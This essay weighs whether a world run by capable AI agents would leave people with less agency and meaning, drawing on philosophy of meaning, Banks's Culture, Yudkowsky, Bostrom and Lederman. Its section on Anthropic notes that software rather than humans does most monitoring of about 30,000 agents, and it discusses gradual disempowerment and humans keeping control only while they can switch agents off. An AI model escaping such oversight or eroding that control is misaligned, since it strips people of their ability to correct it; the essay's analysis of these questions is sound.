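# Would a world centred on AI leave people with less agency and meaning?

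## What the two sides disagree about

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts in the world with little supervision. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list piloting vehicles, making financial trades and proposing diagnoses among the jobs that AI systems already do. An AI-centred future is one in which such systems do most of a society's producing, deciding and coordinating. The term leaves open whether people would live well in that future.

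Critics of a world centred on AI hold that people would lose influence over their own lives, and with it much of what makes a life meaningful. Others reply that human values never depended on people being the most capable beings. Most of the argument is about AI that works well, and neither side needs to assume that it would be hostile or faulty.

### Four terms and a town council

Agency is a person's ability to form aims, act on them and make a difference by doing so. Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, break agency into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less independently. Each comes in degrees. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several of them, and so does a sponge larva looking for a place to settle on a reef. But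 a person may have all seven and still find that things would have gone the same way without her. Critics of an AI-centred future worry most about people losing this ability to make a difference.

Collective agency is people's ability to set and revise the direction of their society together. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group can be an agent in its own right. Meaning in life is what makes a life worthwhile or significant, as distinct from pleasant. Human dominance is the position of humans as the most capable and powerful beings, able to decide what happens to all others.

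These four are easy to confuse, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a town council brings in AI agents to plan bus routes, schedule school repairs and negotiate with contractors. The agents are better at this than the councillors. Buses arrive on time and the budget balances. The councillors still meet, but they approve the agents' draft on every item because rejecting it would leave residents worse off.

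One councillor wants to keep a branch library open. She can still speak and vote, but the AI agents have already weighed everything she could say, and the library will stay open or close whatever she does. She has less agency in this part of her life, although she has lost no rights. She may have as much as ever at home, or in the choir she runs.

Whether the town has kept its collective agency depends on details not yet given in the story. If residents vote each year on what the agents should aim for, and could dismiss the agents, the town still sets its own direction even though individual councillors contribute little. If nobody understands the trade-offs well enough to revise the aims, or the town depends on the agents too heavily to dismiss them, it has lost its collective agency, even though its meetings and elections may continue as before.

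Dominance is a separate matter with two parts, being the best at governing and having the power to decide. Humans in this town are no longer the best at governing, but they keep the power to decide for as long as they can switch the agents off. The councillor may not care about being the best. She was probably never the best planner in the room, and it is not obvious why it should matter to her whether the better planner is a colleague or a machine.

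Her evenings are now free and she may well be happier, but her life could still have become less meaningful. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas argues for a "humanistic" ethics of AI, in which the procedures people adopt matter as well as the outcomes, and taking part, alone and with others, is central to human well-being. If he is right, the town could lose something of value even if all its decisions improved.

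### Three claims, and the replies to each

The critics' concern is best read as a chain of three claims:

1. The takeover claim: AI will take over most work, most decisions and much of people's companionship.
2. The agency claim: this will reduce people's agency, singly or together.
3. The meaning claim: people with less agency have less meaning in their lives.

The concern needs all three, and the replies to it attack different ones.

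Some critics deny the takeover claim. They expect that AI will stay an assistant, or will spread slowly and unevenly, and that people will keep most of their work and nearly all of their friends. This may be a good forecast, but it doesn't address the rest of the argument, including whether a takeover would be bad if it happened.

Others respond by accepting the takeover but denying that it reduces people's agency. Delegation often lets a person do more, and on this view a person with AI agents is like an employer with excellent staff. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action instead of just naming the destination. They also note that, for now, the people who operate AI agents set most of the goals, while the agents choose sub-goals and plans.

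The picture has two weaknesses, and Chai and Railton supply material for both. First, giving the car more autonomy leaves people with less control. Second, agents don't need to get their goals from outside, since agents in nature revise their final goals as well as their plans. The councillor is therefore worse off than the taxi passenger, who knows where she wants to go, because the AI agents are also better than the councillor at choosing goals. Critics add that such losses could build up across a whole society through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and consent.

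A more radical objection is that the agency claim is badly formed. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is a status people ascribe to one another in particular settings, tied to who has to answer for what, rather than a property that an individual has more or less of. They criticise talk of "increasingly agentic" AI, which they think conveniently moves blame from companies to software, but their argument applies to people too. If people don't have agency in measurable amounts, no technology can leave them with less of it.

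I think the concern survives this, in a slightly altered form.

One can ask how often the library decision follows what the councillor wants, or whether residents still hold her accountable for it, without reducing her agency to a single number. Timaite and Castelle's argument does count against surveys that claim to measure a person's agency on a scale.

The remaining replies grant a loss of agency but deny that meaning goes with it. The best known holds that human values rest on care, a lasting concern for people and other creatures, which does not depend on being needed or being best. Similarly, the speaker in Noema's *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* describes the effort to hold on to old distinctions between humans and machines as "a nostalgia for human exceptionalism". This is a fair answer to a critic who minds losing first place, but a poor one to the councillor, who complained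 that her vote changes nothing. Successionists, who believe that AI may rightly replace humanity if it is more valuable, can accept the whole chain and deny only that the loss to humans settles what ought to happen.

### What makes a life meaningful

Whether the meaning claim is true depends on what meaning is. Philosophers have three main kinds of account, which lead to different conclusions about a person whose efforts nobody needs any more. Suppose the councillor keeps drafting transport plans at home, although the agents' plans are always at least as good.

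On subjective accounts, a person's life has meaning when she cares about what she is doing. Richard Taylor's classic example, in *Good and Evil* (1970), is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemn to roll a stone up a hill for ever. Taylor imagined that the gods also give him a desire to roll stones. The labour still produces nothing, but Sisyphus now has exactly the life he wants, and Taylor concluded that the meaning of a life comes from within. If he is right, and drafting plans still absorbs the councillor, her life has lost no meaning just because nobody needs them. Whether AI would leave people with less meaning then depends on whether those who find themselves unneeded stop caring about what they do. Many probably would. But anything that restored their interest would also restore the meaning, including a drug or a flattering chatbot, and many philosophers take this as a reason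 to reject the account.

On objective accounts, meaning depends on the real value of what a person does or brings about, whatever she feels. These accounts disagree about whether it matters that the same good would have come about without her. Aaron Smuts, in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life* (2013), ties meaning to the good that a person causes and holds that this makes no difference. Ben Bramble, in *Consequentialism about Meaning in Life* (2015), holds that a life as a whole was meaningful if the world was in some way better for the person's having existed. If the council adopts one of the councillor's plans when the agents would have produced an equally good one within the hour, she has still caused some good, and on Smuts's account it counts. On Bramble's, the plan adds nothing, and she must look for meaning where she still makes a difference, perhaps with her children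 or her choir. If the council doesn't use her plans, neither account gives her any credit for what they might have done for the buses.

Susan Wolf combines the two approaches in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). For Wolf, a life is meaningful when a person loves things worthy of love and engages with them positively. The love and the worthiness of its object are both necessary. Taylor's contented Sisyphus therefore does not have a meaningful life, because stone-rolling is not worth his devotion. Nor does a doctor find meaning in her work if she does much good but feels nothing for it.

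On Wolf's view, the verdict on the councillor depends on what made town planning worthwhile. If its worth lay entirely in the buses, her drafts are now only a private amusement. If some of it lay in neighbours working out together how to live, the agents have not supplied that, and she could still take part in it. Wolf also counts protecting or honouring a valuable thing as a way of engaging with it, alongside creating it. This gives an unneeded person more ways to find meaning than an account on which only results count, and defenders of the care reply can draw on it. A critic can answer that honouring what others have made is a less meaningful life than making it.

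So the claim that people would have less meaning is strongest on an account like Bramble's, but even then it applies only to the parts of life where a machine would have done as well.

### How much AI agents do now

The most detailed figures on AI agents come from Anthropic, which builds them, and describe its own staff. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out how much of the firm's research and development AI performs, how well the firm oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The paper rates AI's share of the work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

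According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic's model Claude reached that level for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. For more than 90% of the work, AI either led the work or did large chunks of it under close human direction. None of the work reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records, so these figures are the company's estimates of its own work.

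The oversight figures bear more directly on the agency claim. Raj reports that around 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Software screened their actions and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 went to a human. Staff also supervise the tasks they hand out, so human oversight extends beyond those 50 cases, but at this scale other software does most of the checking.

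Outsiders can verify only some of this. METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to a summary by Globaia, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

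An AI laboratory is far from a typical workplace, but the Census Bureau surveys American businesses in general every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026. The share is much higher among large firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a recent average of 40.7% for those with 250 or more employees. He also warns that older figures are not comparable, because in November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

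FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, which is much higher than the Census figure. Its data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may not resemble American firms in general, so the Census figure is safer to rely on.

Neither figure measures the use of AI agents. A firm counts as using AI even if its owner only asks a chatbot to tidy up an email, which puts nobody's agency at stake. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that in a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its small-business programme, 86% used AI in 2026 but only 18% used agentic AI. Agent use is also concentrated in software engineering, which made up nearly half of agents' tool calls (the steps in which an agent operates another program) through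 Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

The takeover described in the claim has begun in software and AI research but has barely started in most other work. The change at Anthropic happened quickly, over six months, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the low figures elsewhere. None of these figures covers companionship, which is one of the claim's three parts.

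### What evidence could settle

Researchers can test the takeover claim and the agency claim with data. Usage records and business surveys track how much people hand over to AI. Experiments can check whether people who rely on AI persist less or lose skills, and history includes groups that lost their leading position but kept their influence, as well as groups that lost both. The theory of institutions suggests how a takeover could lead to a loss of agency, and later data could support or refute its predictions.

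The claim that people would have less meaning in their lives needs argument. Imagined cases are useful because an author can keep people safe and comfortable, remove only their influence, and ask whether anything of value has been lost. Readers' reactions are some evidence, though authors can steer them by the way they tell the story.

Even surveys of users could not settle the disagreement between Taylor and Smuts. If a survey found that people who pass their decisions to AI agents feel that their lives matter less, Taylor would have to take that finding very seriously. Smuts would consider it irrelevant, because on his account a life can be full of meaning that the person living it does not notice.

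## Imagined societies run by benevolent machines

Writers can explore whether people could live well without being needed by imagining benevolent machines that do everything. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks did this in his stories about a civilisation called the Culture. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later took the idea further, to a world in which people have no practical reason to do anything.

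### The Culture

Between 1987 and his death in 2013, Iain M. Banks set at least eight novels in the Culture, a society of some thirty trillion people. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its starships and giant artificial habitats. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks described a society without laws, where nothing is compulsory and the little work that people do resembles a hobby. Its people live for about four centuries and can switch off pain at will. According to *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* in The New Atlantis, no Mind harms a person, and citizens who want privacy can tell the Minds to stop monitoring their conversations.

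The Culture has a kind of democracy. Any citizen can call a vote on any issue, and every human or machine the result would affect has one vote. Before the largest war in the novels, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority who opposed the war broke away and stayed neutral. But machines carry out most decisions, while humans take turns as liaison officers. Starships need no crew, and Banks described the humans aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He added that even the most arrogant ship will at least pretend to be interested when the humans propose a detour.

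These people have a great deal of personal freedom and some collective agency, but Banks thought they would lack something. *Consider Phlebas*, the first of the novels, names one desire that the Culture cannot satisfy from its own resources, "the urge not to feel useless". The Culture's answer is Contact, a branch that seeks out less advanced civilisations and sometimes intervenes in their history for their benefit. In interviews with Roberts (2014), Banks compared the Culture at its worst to a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the villagers, though he thought this was better than nothing.

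This remedy is limited, because Contact is only a small part of the Culture. In Banks's essay, its good works let everyone else feel "vicariously useful". The Culture can also adjust the amount of human supervision in its factories to suit the number of people who want to supervise, but a supervisor who learned that her job existed for her sake might well stop feeling useful. Banks told Roberts that the Culture's artists create for enjoyment, knowing that almost any Mind could do it better. That is a good reason to paint, but it doesn't make anyone else need the painting. Banks held, much like Richard Taylor, that people make their own meanings, and on that view enjoyment may be all the artists require.

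### The same world without the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that the Culture's games have no lasting consequences, that its citizens ask a Mind for what they want instead of working out how to get it, and that they don't get any cleverer in four hundred years. But he thought the main problem was the Minds themselves.

Yudkowsky compared them with Aslan, the divine lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children help to defeat the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army before they arrive and could have won without them. He thought the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left out Aslan and let the children lead the army.

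Yudkowsky would object to the Culture even if a law stopped Banks's Minds from manipulating people. He asks readers which of two versions of the Culture they would prefer, one with Minds and one without, if both had the same technology, health, wealth and freedom. Readers who dislike some other feature, such as dying at four hundred, can suppose it fixed in both. He plainly expects them to prefer the version without Minds, where nobody takes over "the role of main character" from the humans.

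A reader may object that the comparison is impossible because the Minds produce the wealth. Yudkowsky replies that this makes them a necessary evil, which people accept for what the Minds supply. He is right that anyone who would drop the Minds if the wealth stayed must see some drawback in having them. But the comparison doesn't show how large that drawback is. Someone might only slightly prefer the Culture without Minds, and gladly accept a thousand Minds if they brought a cure for cancer.

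Yudkowsky explains the preference by saying that humans need to be needed and the Minds do not need them. He says Contact cannot meet that need, because the Minds would do its good works better and faster, and he doubts that rescuing others could give life lasting meaning anyway.

Yudkowsky's complaint is mostly about lost agency, and only partly about lost dominance. He believes the universe is so large that minds far greater than his exist somewhere in it, and this doesn't trouble him. He objects to greater beings acting in the same place as people, on the same problems. He sometimes asks for more, as when he imagines a future with "no higher beings above us", but his argument doesn't depend on that.

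Yudkowsky offers two remedies. One is to keep superintelligences off people's "local playing field". People would raise their own intelligence at a pace that suited a good life, and decide later what other minds to create. The other is to give human-level minds a different emotional make-up, so that they don't feel overshadowed. He suggests this only for minds that do not exist yet, not for living people.

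He would also prefer the first superintelligence to have no consciousness, partly because nobody could undo the creation of a new kind of sentient being. That may be wise, but it wouldn't help people who want others to need them. The councillor would be just as superfluous beside an AI planner that felt nothing, and she would regain a role only if it left some of the planning to her.

The first remedy therefore matters more, but a reader objected in a comment on the essay that people would improve themselves at different speeds, and somebody impatient would soon overshadow the rest. Yudkowsky replied that a single controlling authority could fence off those who grew too fast, or slow down time as they experienced it. But that authority would have to be stronger than everyone else. People would keep their agency by accepting a power above them, and so give up human dominance. That may be a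 good bargain, but it falls short of a future with no higher beings.

### Tyrants, variety and minor characters

Another reader argued that people do need the Minds, because ambitious humans have wrecked civilisations before and would again. In Banks's essay, most of the Culture's megalomaniacs find satisfaction in elaborate games. If one takes a ship to a backward planet to make himself emperor, Contact follows him and does what it thinks necessary to prevent harm.

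This argument doesn't answer Yudkowsky, because he stipulated that both versions of the Culture were equally free. It is a prediction that the version without Minds would not stay free for long. If it is correct, it matters a great deal to anyone choosing between real futures. But it would justify a much smaller role for Minds than they have in the Culture. A Mind whose only job was to stop tyrants could leave government, research and exploration to people, who would keep their agency for as long as the Mind allowed it.

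Another reader would welcome new superintelligences, at least for the diversity they would add. A galaxy with many kinds of mind may well be better than a galaxy with one. This is a reason for Minds to exist, and Yudkowsky expects that they eventually will, perhaps because people will have grown into them. But it isn't a reason for Minds to do what people would otherwise do. If people stopped attempting whatever the Minds did better, there might even be less variety in how people lived.

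The same reader made a better objection, which was that they did not expect to be the main character in either world and so saw nothing to lose. Almost nobody alive today shapes the course of civilisation, and few people grieve over it. If "main character" describes humanity's place in the galaxy, losing the role would make very little difference to an ordinary person. But Yudkowsky's point about being needed still holds, because it applies on a smaller scale. A nurse is not the main character of history, but her patients need her, and in the Culture a Mind could look after them better. Yudkowsky's argument would be stronger without the talk of main characters.

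It also needs a limit. Another reader observed that people who want responsibility for what they care about most will still call a plumber when a tap breaks. Machines could take over the plumbing without making anyone's life less meaningful. It is harder to say which other tasks are like plumbing. For the councillor, setting bus timetables might be, but deciding the future of the branch library is not.

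### Shallow and deep redundancy

People in the Culture still study, climb mountains and bring up children. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would happen if these activities lost their point as well. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits, machines are safe, and human effort serves no practical purpose.

He distinguishes two ways in which people could become redundant. Chace, a writer on AI who reviewed the book, describes shallow redundancy as a state in which machines do everything that people now do for money, and do it better and more cheaply. A few jobs might survive because customers want them done by a conscious being, or by one with moral standing (a being whose interests count for its own sake), but conscious machines could take those too. People would still have their hobbies, friendships and unpaid projects.

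Bostrom regards this as the easier problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom's solution is a leisure culture that would educate people for conversation, art, sport, nature and spiritual life. Hammerton, a philosopher, found this part of the book persuasive and thought it had interesting historical precedents.

In deep redundancy, leisure and self-improvement lose their practical point too. Exercise becomes unnecessary if microscopic robots can condition people's bodies while they sleep, and so does study if an AI can edit knowledge directly into their brains. Machines might even raise children better than parents do. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, Bostrom finds that many activities people think they value for their own sake owe much of their appeal to being useful. A gardener who sincerely says she gardens for the love of it may still lose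 interest once the garden grows just as well without her.

Under shallow redundancy, the councillor can go on drafting transport plans at home to learn about her town and keep her mind sharp. Under deep redundancy, she has quicker ways to do both, so if she still drafts plans, it must be for some other reason.

People in a solved world could also redesign their own minds, so they would never have to feel bored. Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Chace reports Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs and carves hundreds of thousands of them. Peer's life is profoundly boring even though he never feels bored. He is in much the same position as Taylor's contented Sisyphus.

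### What Bostrom thinks would survive

Bostrom is nevertheless optimistic. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he built up a picture of a good life in a solved world by adding one kind of value at a time. He began with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly and which might matter most. He then added what he calls experience texture, meaning that people would take their pleasure in something, such as beauty or an understanding of the truth. Next he added artificial purpose, which people can create by setting themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole.

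None of this requires anyone to be needed, but his next addition does. Suppose Ann cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do something herself. A machine can't do it for her, because Ben wants it done by Ann. She then has a real purpose, even though every machine is more capable than she is. Traditions work similarly on a larger scale. A community's descendants would not keep its tradition going by building robots to perform its rituals. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* uses Bostrom's term for this, "sociocultural entanglement", and gives the example of a gift made by hand for a loved one.

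Finally, Bostrom thinks people overlook subtler values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape, when they have urgent needs to meet. He told Clearer Thinking that these values are like stars, which are there in the daytime but can't be seen until the sun has set.

He also considers whether such lives would be meaningful as well as pleasant. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a life is meaningful partly because the person directs herself towards the good in a way that produces value. People in a solved world could not meet this condition if their efforts added nothing. According to Hammerton, Bostrom asks why being a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good should not be enough. Such a life could be meaningful on Wolf's account, but not on Metz's.

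### What the reviewers doubted

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, considers a version of the Ann and Ben case in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and calls it a little gimmicky. He is right about that version, because the need exists only to give the climber something to do. But people have many needs of this kind without inventing them. A child who wants her father to watch her swim did not adopt the wish for his benefit, and a film of the race would not satisfy it. Bostrom's answer is good for needs like hers, but much weaker for people who have nobody to want them in particular. It would fail if people came to prefer machines as company, which Bostrom thinks some might.

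Alexander also doubts that sport would stay exciting if science could predict every result, or that prayer would mean much to people with no unmet needs. He prefers Bostrom's passing mention of zones where people suspend utopia, so that a climber who falls really dies. Someone would have to decide whether rescuers may enter when a dying climber changes her mind. Alexander takes this as a sign that politics could still give people something to do.

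Politics is a more promising answer than he makes it seem. One objection is that if AI agents are better than people at choosing goals, they could settle the rule about rescue too. But Bostrom points out that a ritual continues only if the community performs it, and perhaps a rule about how a community wants to live is likewise its own only if its members make it. The Culture's referendums might then be worth holding even if every Mind could forecast the result. Voting would preserve collective agency only if the vote decided what happened, so it wouldn't help the councillor, whose council approves whatever the agents draft.

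Chace rejects the idea of a solved world, because every past solution has uncovered new problems. He may well be right, but new problems would not make people useful again if machines were also best at solving them.

For now, the shallow problem is more pressing. Agatonović (2025), writing about Bostrom's book, points out that work has traditionally been a means of self-realisation, so losing it could affect people more deeply than the word "shallow" suggests. Hammerton expects many readers to see little urgency in a problem that depends on robots in the bloodstream and edited brains. He also objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh one good against another, so readers can't judge whether enormous pleasure would make up for a shortage of meaning, as Bostrom suggests it might. Hammerton adds that Bostrom doesn't defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals.

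### How far to trust the imagined cases

An imagined case can change one thing at a time, whereas people who lose their jobs in real life often lose income and companionship too. Hammerton reports that Bostrom hopes his extreme case will work as a "philosophical particle accelerator", separating human values into their elements.

Yudkowsky's comparison of the Culture with and without its Minds changes several things at once. The Minds do everything best, they run things, and nobody can hope to outrank them. A reader who prefers the Culture without them might be reacting to any of these facts. One reader of the essay suspected the reason was status, arguing that nearly everyone wants to be exceptional at something and only a few can be.

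Two variations that Yudkowsky does not try could test this suspicion. In the first, the Minds remain but nobody ever learns who did what, so no one's rank can suffer. A reader who no longer objected to the Minds would have been worried about status. In the second, the Minds keep all their abilities but only give advice when asked. A reader who was content with that would have been worried about agency.

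It is hard to rule out that the wish to be needed is a habit, formed in a world where most people had to work. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that people's goals depend on their present situation, so a very different life can seem like somebody else's. Medieval peasants dreamed of a land of endless food and rest, which appeals less to people with full refrigerators. Bostrom is similarly cautious about AI companions. Many people are disgusted by the idea of preferring them to human friends, but he wants to know whether their disgust has a good reason or is only a prejudice, which a generation that grew up with such companions might not share.

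Stories also add bias, because they need protagonists. Banks's plots rely heavily on Contact and its agents, and Banks warned that Contact was no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful country. Alexander wishes Bostrom had written a story set in his utopia, and thinks a fair test is whether anyone could write one in which the characters' lives looked happy and meaningful. A successful story would be some evidence for Bostrom, but an unsuccessful one would be only weak evidence against him, since many good lives would make dull novels.

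One critic complained in the comments on the essay that Yudkowsky was merely listing his wishes, and asked for arguments that engaged with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky replied that he knew no way to argue about what people value for its own sake, except by describing cases that bring out the preference. This concedes too much, because one can also check whether a preference survives changes to the case and whether other people share it. Several of his readers did not share his, including one who asked to be sent to the Culture.

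Even if the wish to be needed is only a habit, the people living through the change would still have it. Yudkowsky gives their wishes weight for this reason, though he allows that minds created later might feel differently. His comparison is therefore better evidence about what people alive today could lose than about whether someone born in the Culture, who never expected to be needed, would be missing anything.

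## Arguments that meaning depends on achievement and responsibility

Imagined societies can show that people want to be needed, but not whether they would lose anything important if nobody needed them. To answer that, philosophers have tried to identify the particular goods that would be lost, concentrating on achievement and on responsibility for what happens to others.

### Lederman on discovery

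Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, an essay that appeared in 2025 and again in 2026, asks whether his own fits of dread about automation point to a real loss. He is a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin. He sets aside poverty and catastrophe and considers the best case, in which machines do all work better than people and everyone benefits. The argument that tempts him runs as follows:

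1. Making a discovery is valuable in itself, apart from anything that comes of it.
2. Discoveries are scarce, because a territory can have only one first explorer.
3. Machines may reach all the remaining territory before people do.
4. People could then no longer lead lives devoted to discovery, and humanity would have lost something it could not replace.

His model is polar exploration. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and wrote of arriving "without the reward of priority". The age of dogsleds was over by 1926, when Amundsen himself crossed the North Pole in an airship.

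Lederman ends up rejecting the claim that discovery is valuable in itself. If it emerged that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think that Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still relieved enormous suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for the joy, understanding or practical help it brings, whoever made it first.

The example is persuasive about whether a discoverer must be first, but AI, unlike the alien, could also supply the benefits of its discoveries. The alien never sent anyone penicillin, so patients still depended on Fleming's discovery. A closer comparison would be a Fleming who finds the mould in a world where every pharmacy already stocks the drug. He would have the joy and the understanding, but he wouldn't save anyone. On an account like Bramble's, where meaning depends on whether the world was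 better for a person's having existed, he would have lost a great deal.

Lederman discusses this larger loss as the loss of service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs. He thinks service is clearly good in itself and agrees that humanity would lose something if it ended. The young Karl Marx would have gone further, since he believed that people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need. But Lederman thinks love, friendship, new kinds of art and freely chosen projects would more than make up for the loss. He argues that most work is bad for the people who do it, and he sees a strange narcissism in regretting the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

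This is a good answer to anyone who would keep disease going for the sake of doctors. But a doctor can be glad that nobody is ill and still have lost something, and Lederman accepts that this is true of him. He compares his feeling to the decline of the local dialects in the Alpine valley where his wife's parents live, which have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and chestnuts dried and then boiled. People there grieve for the dialects without wanting to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He expects his own dread to continue, because even a much better world would end the culture that taught him what to be proud of. He considers this grief reasonable but doesn't take it as evidence that the future would be worse.

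Lederman's argument does less to remove another of his fears. He never expected to be a main character, in Yudkowsky's phrase, but he understands enough of other people's research to feel part of a joint effort. He doubts he could understand the machines' work well enough to feel part of their effort.

### The achievement gap

People who keep their jobs can still lose credit for their work. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described an "achievement gap", in which people can claim less credit for a good outcome because a machine did the decisive part. It mirrors the older idea of a responsibility gap, in which an autonomous machine does harm and nobody is properly to blame.

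Danaher and Nyholm judge the size of an achievement by weighing four things together:

- How valuable the outcome is. Curing a disease counts for more than winning a game, although a harmless outcome with no wider value can still be an achievement.
- How much the person contributed, other than by luck. A lottery winner caused her own wealth by buying the ticket, but she didn't achieve it.
- What it cost her in effort, time and attention. Difficulty that she added for no reason earns her nothing.
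- Whether she did it voluntarily. This matters less than the rest, since a man who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still done something impressive.

Automation tends to reduce how much a worker contributes and the effort she puts in, and it often moves her to less valuable tasks. She may maintain the machines, which Danaher and Nyholm compare to working in a touring musician's road crew, or walk a warehouse route planned by software. People who direct the machines keep more of the credit, but even the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not think of its winning moves.

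Daniel Tigard's reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation threatens achievement at work but finds several ambiguities in the talk of gaps. One is whether the claim is only that automation opens some gaps, or that it leaves people with fewer opportunities for achievement overall. The first claim is hard to deny, because labour-saving machines have done so since the loom. Critics of an AI-centred future need the second, stronger claim, which depends on what displaced workers do next. In the past they could move to work that machines did badly. If AI takes over most of that work too, past experience is a much weaker reason to expect that they will find new opportunities for achievement.

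### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research mathematics is a good test of these ideas because the credit for a theorem normally goes to the people who proved it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, which an unreleased model had largely produced. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

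*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The most celebrated paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros still in question lie along the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the strip, and the new 199-page proof rules them out in a quarter of it.

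It remains uncertain how many of the results are correct. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof establishes only its formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the theorem the paper announces. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet done this for the collection, although they saw little room for a mismatch in the zeta result, whose formal statement is nine lines long. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one.

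Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three papers within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, and the company revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported the same number of withdrawals. It cites Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half. The 372 problems may not all be settled, but even if many of the results failed, the position of the people who had been working on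 the other problems would not change.

### Asking, steering and checking

Suppose a mathematician has spent years on a conjecture and an AI model proves it. How much of the achievement is hers depends on what she did.

She may have only typed in the conjecture and asked for a proof. The theorem is as valuable as if she had proved it herself, and she acted freely. But the request took her no effort, and anyone else could have typed the same words. She would also have needed luck, since OpenAI published results on only about one in eleven of the problems it tried. Her case is therefore close to the lottery winner's. She could still claim credit for thinking of the conjecture, which is sometimes the hardest part. Mathematicians may eventually lose that credit too, because Infobae reports that several of them suspect the model posed some of the problems itself.

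She has a better claim if she steered the model, for example by noticing why its attempts kept failing or telling it to borrow a method from another field. She deserves credit to the extent that the proof depends on what she supplied and the model would not have found it unaided. This can be hard to establish, particularly when the model draws on someone's work without their involvement. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant part of mathematics. He recognised it in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems, which he thought could not be farther apart. The trick is certainly his achievement, but the two solutions are not quite, since he contributed to them without trying to or knowing that he had.

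Checking a finished proof is a greater achievement than Danaher and Nyholm's scheme suggests, since the scheme seems to class it as maintenance, necessary but only supporting work. Someone who catches a sign error keeps other people from building on a false result, and finding one takes skill and patience. A checker who works through a proof until she understands it has also achieved an understanding that no model can achieve for her.

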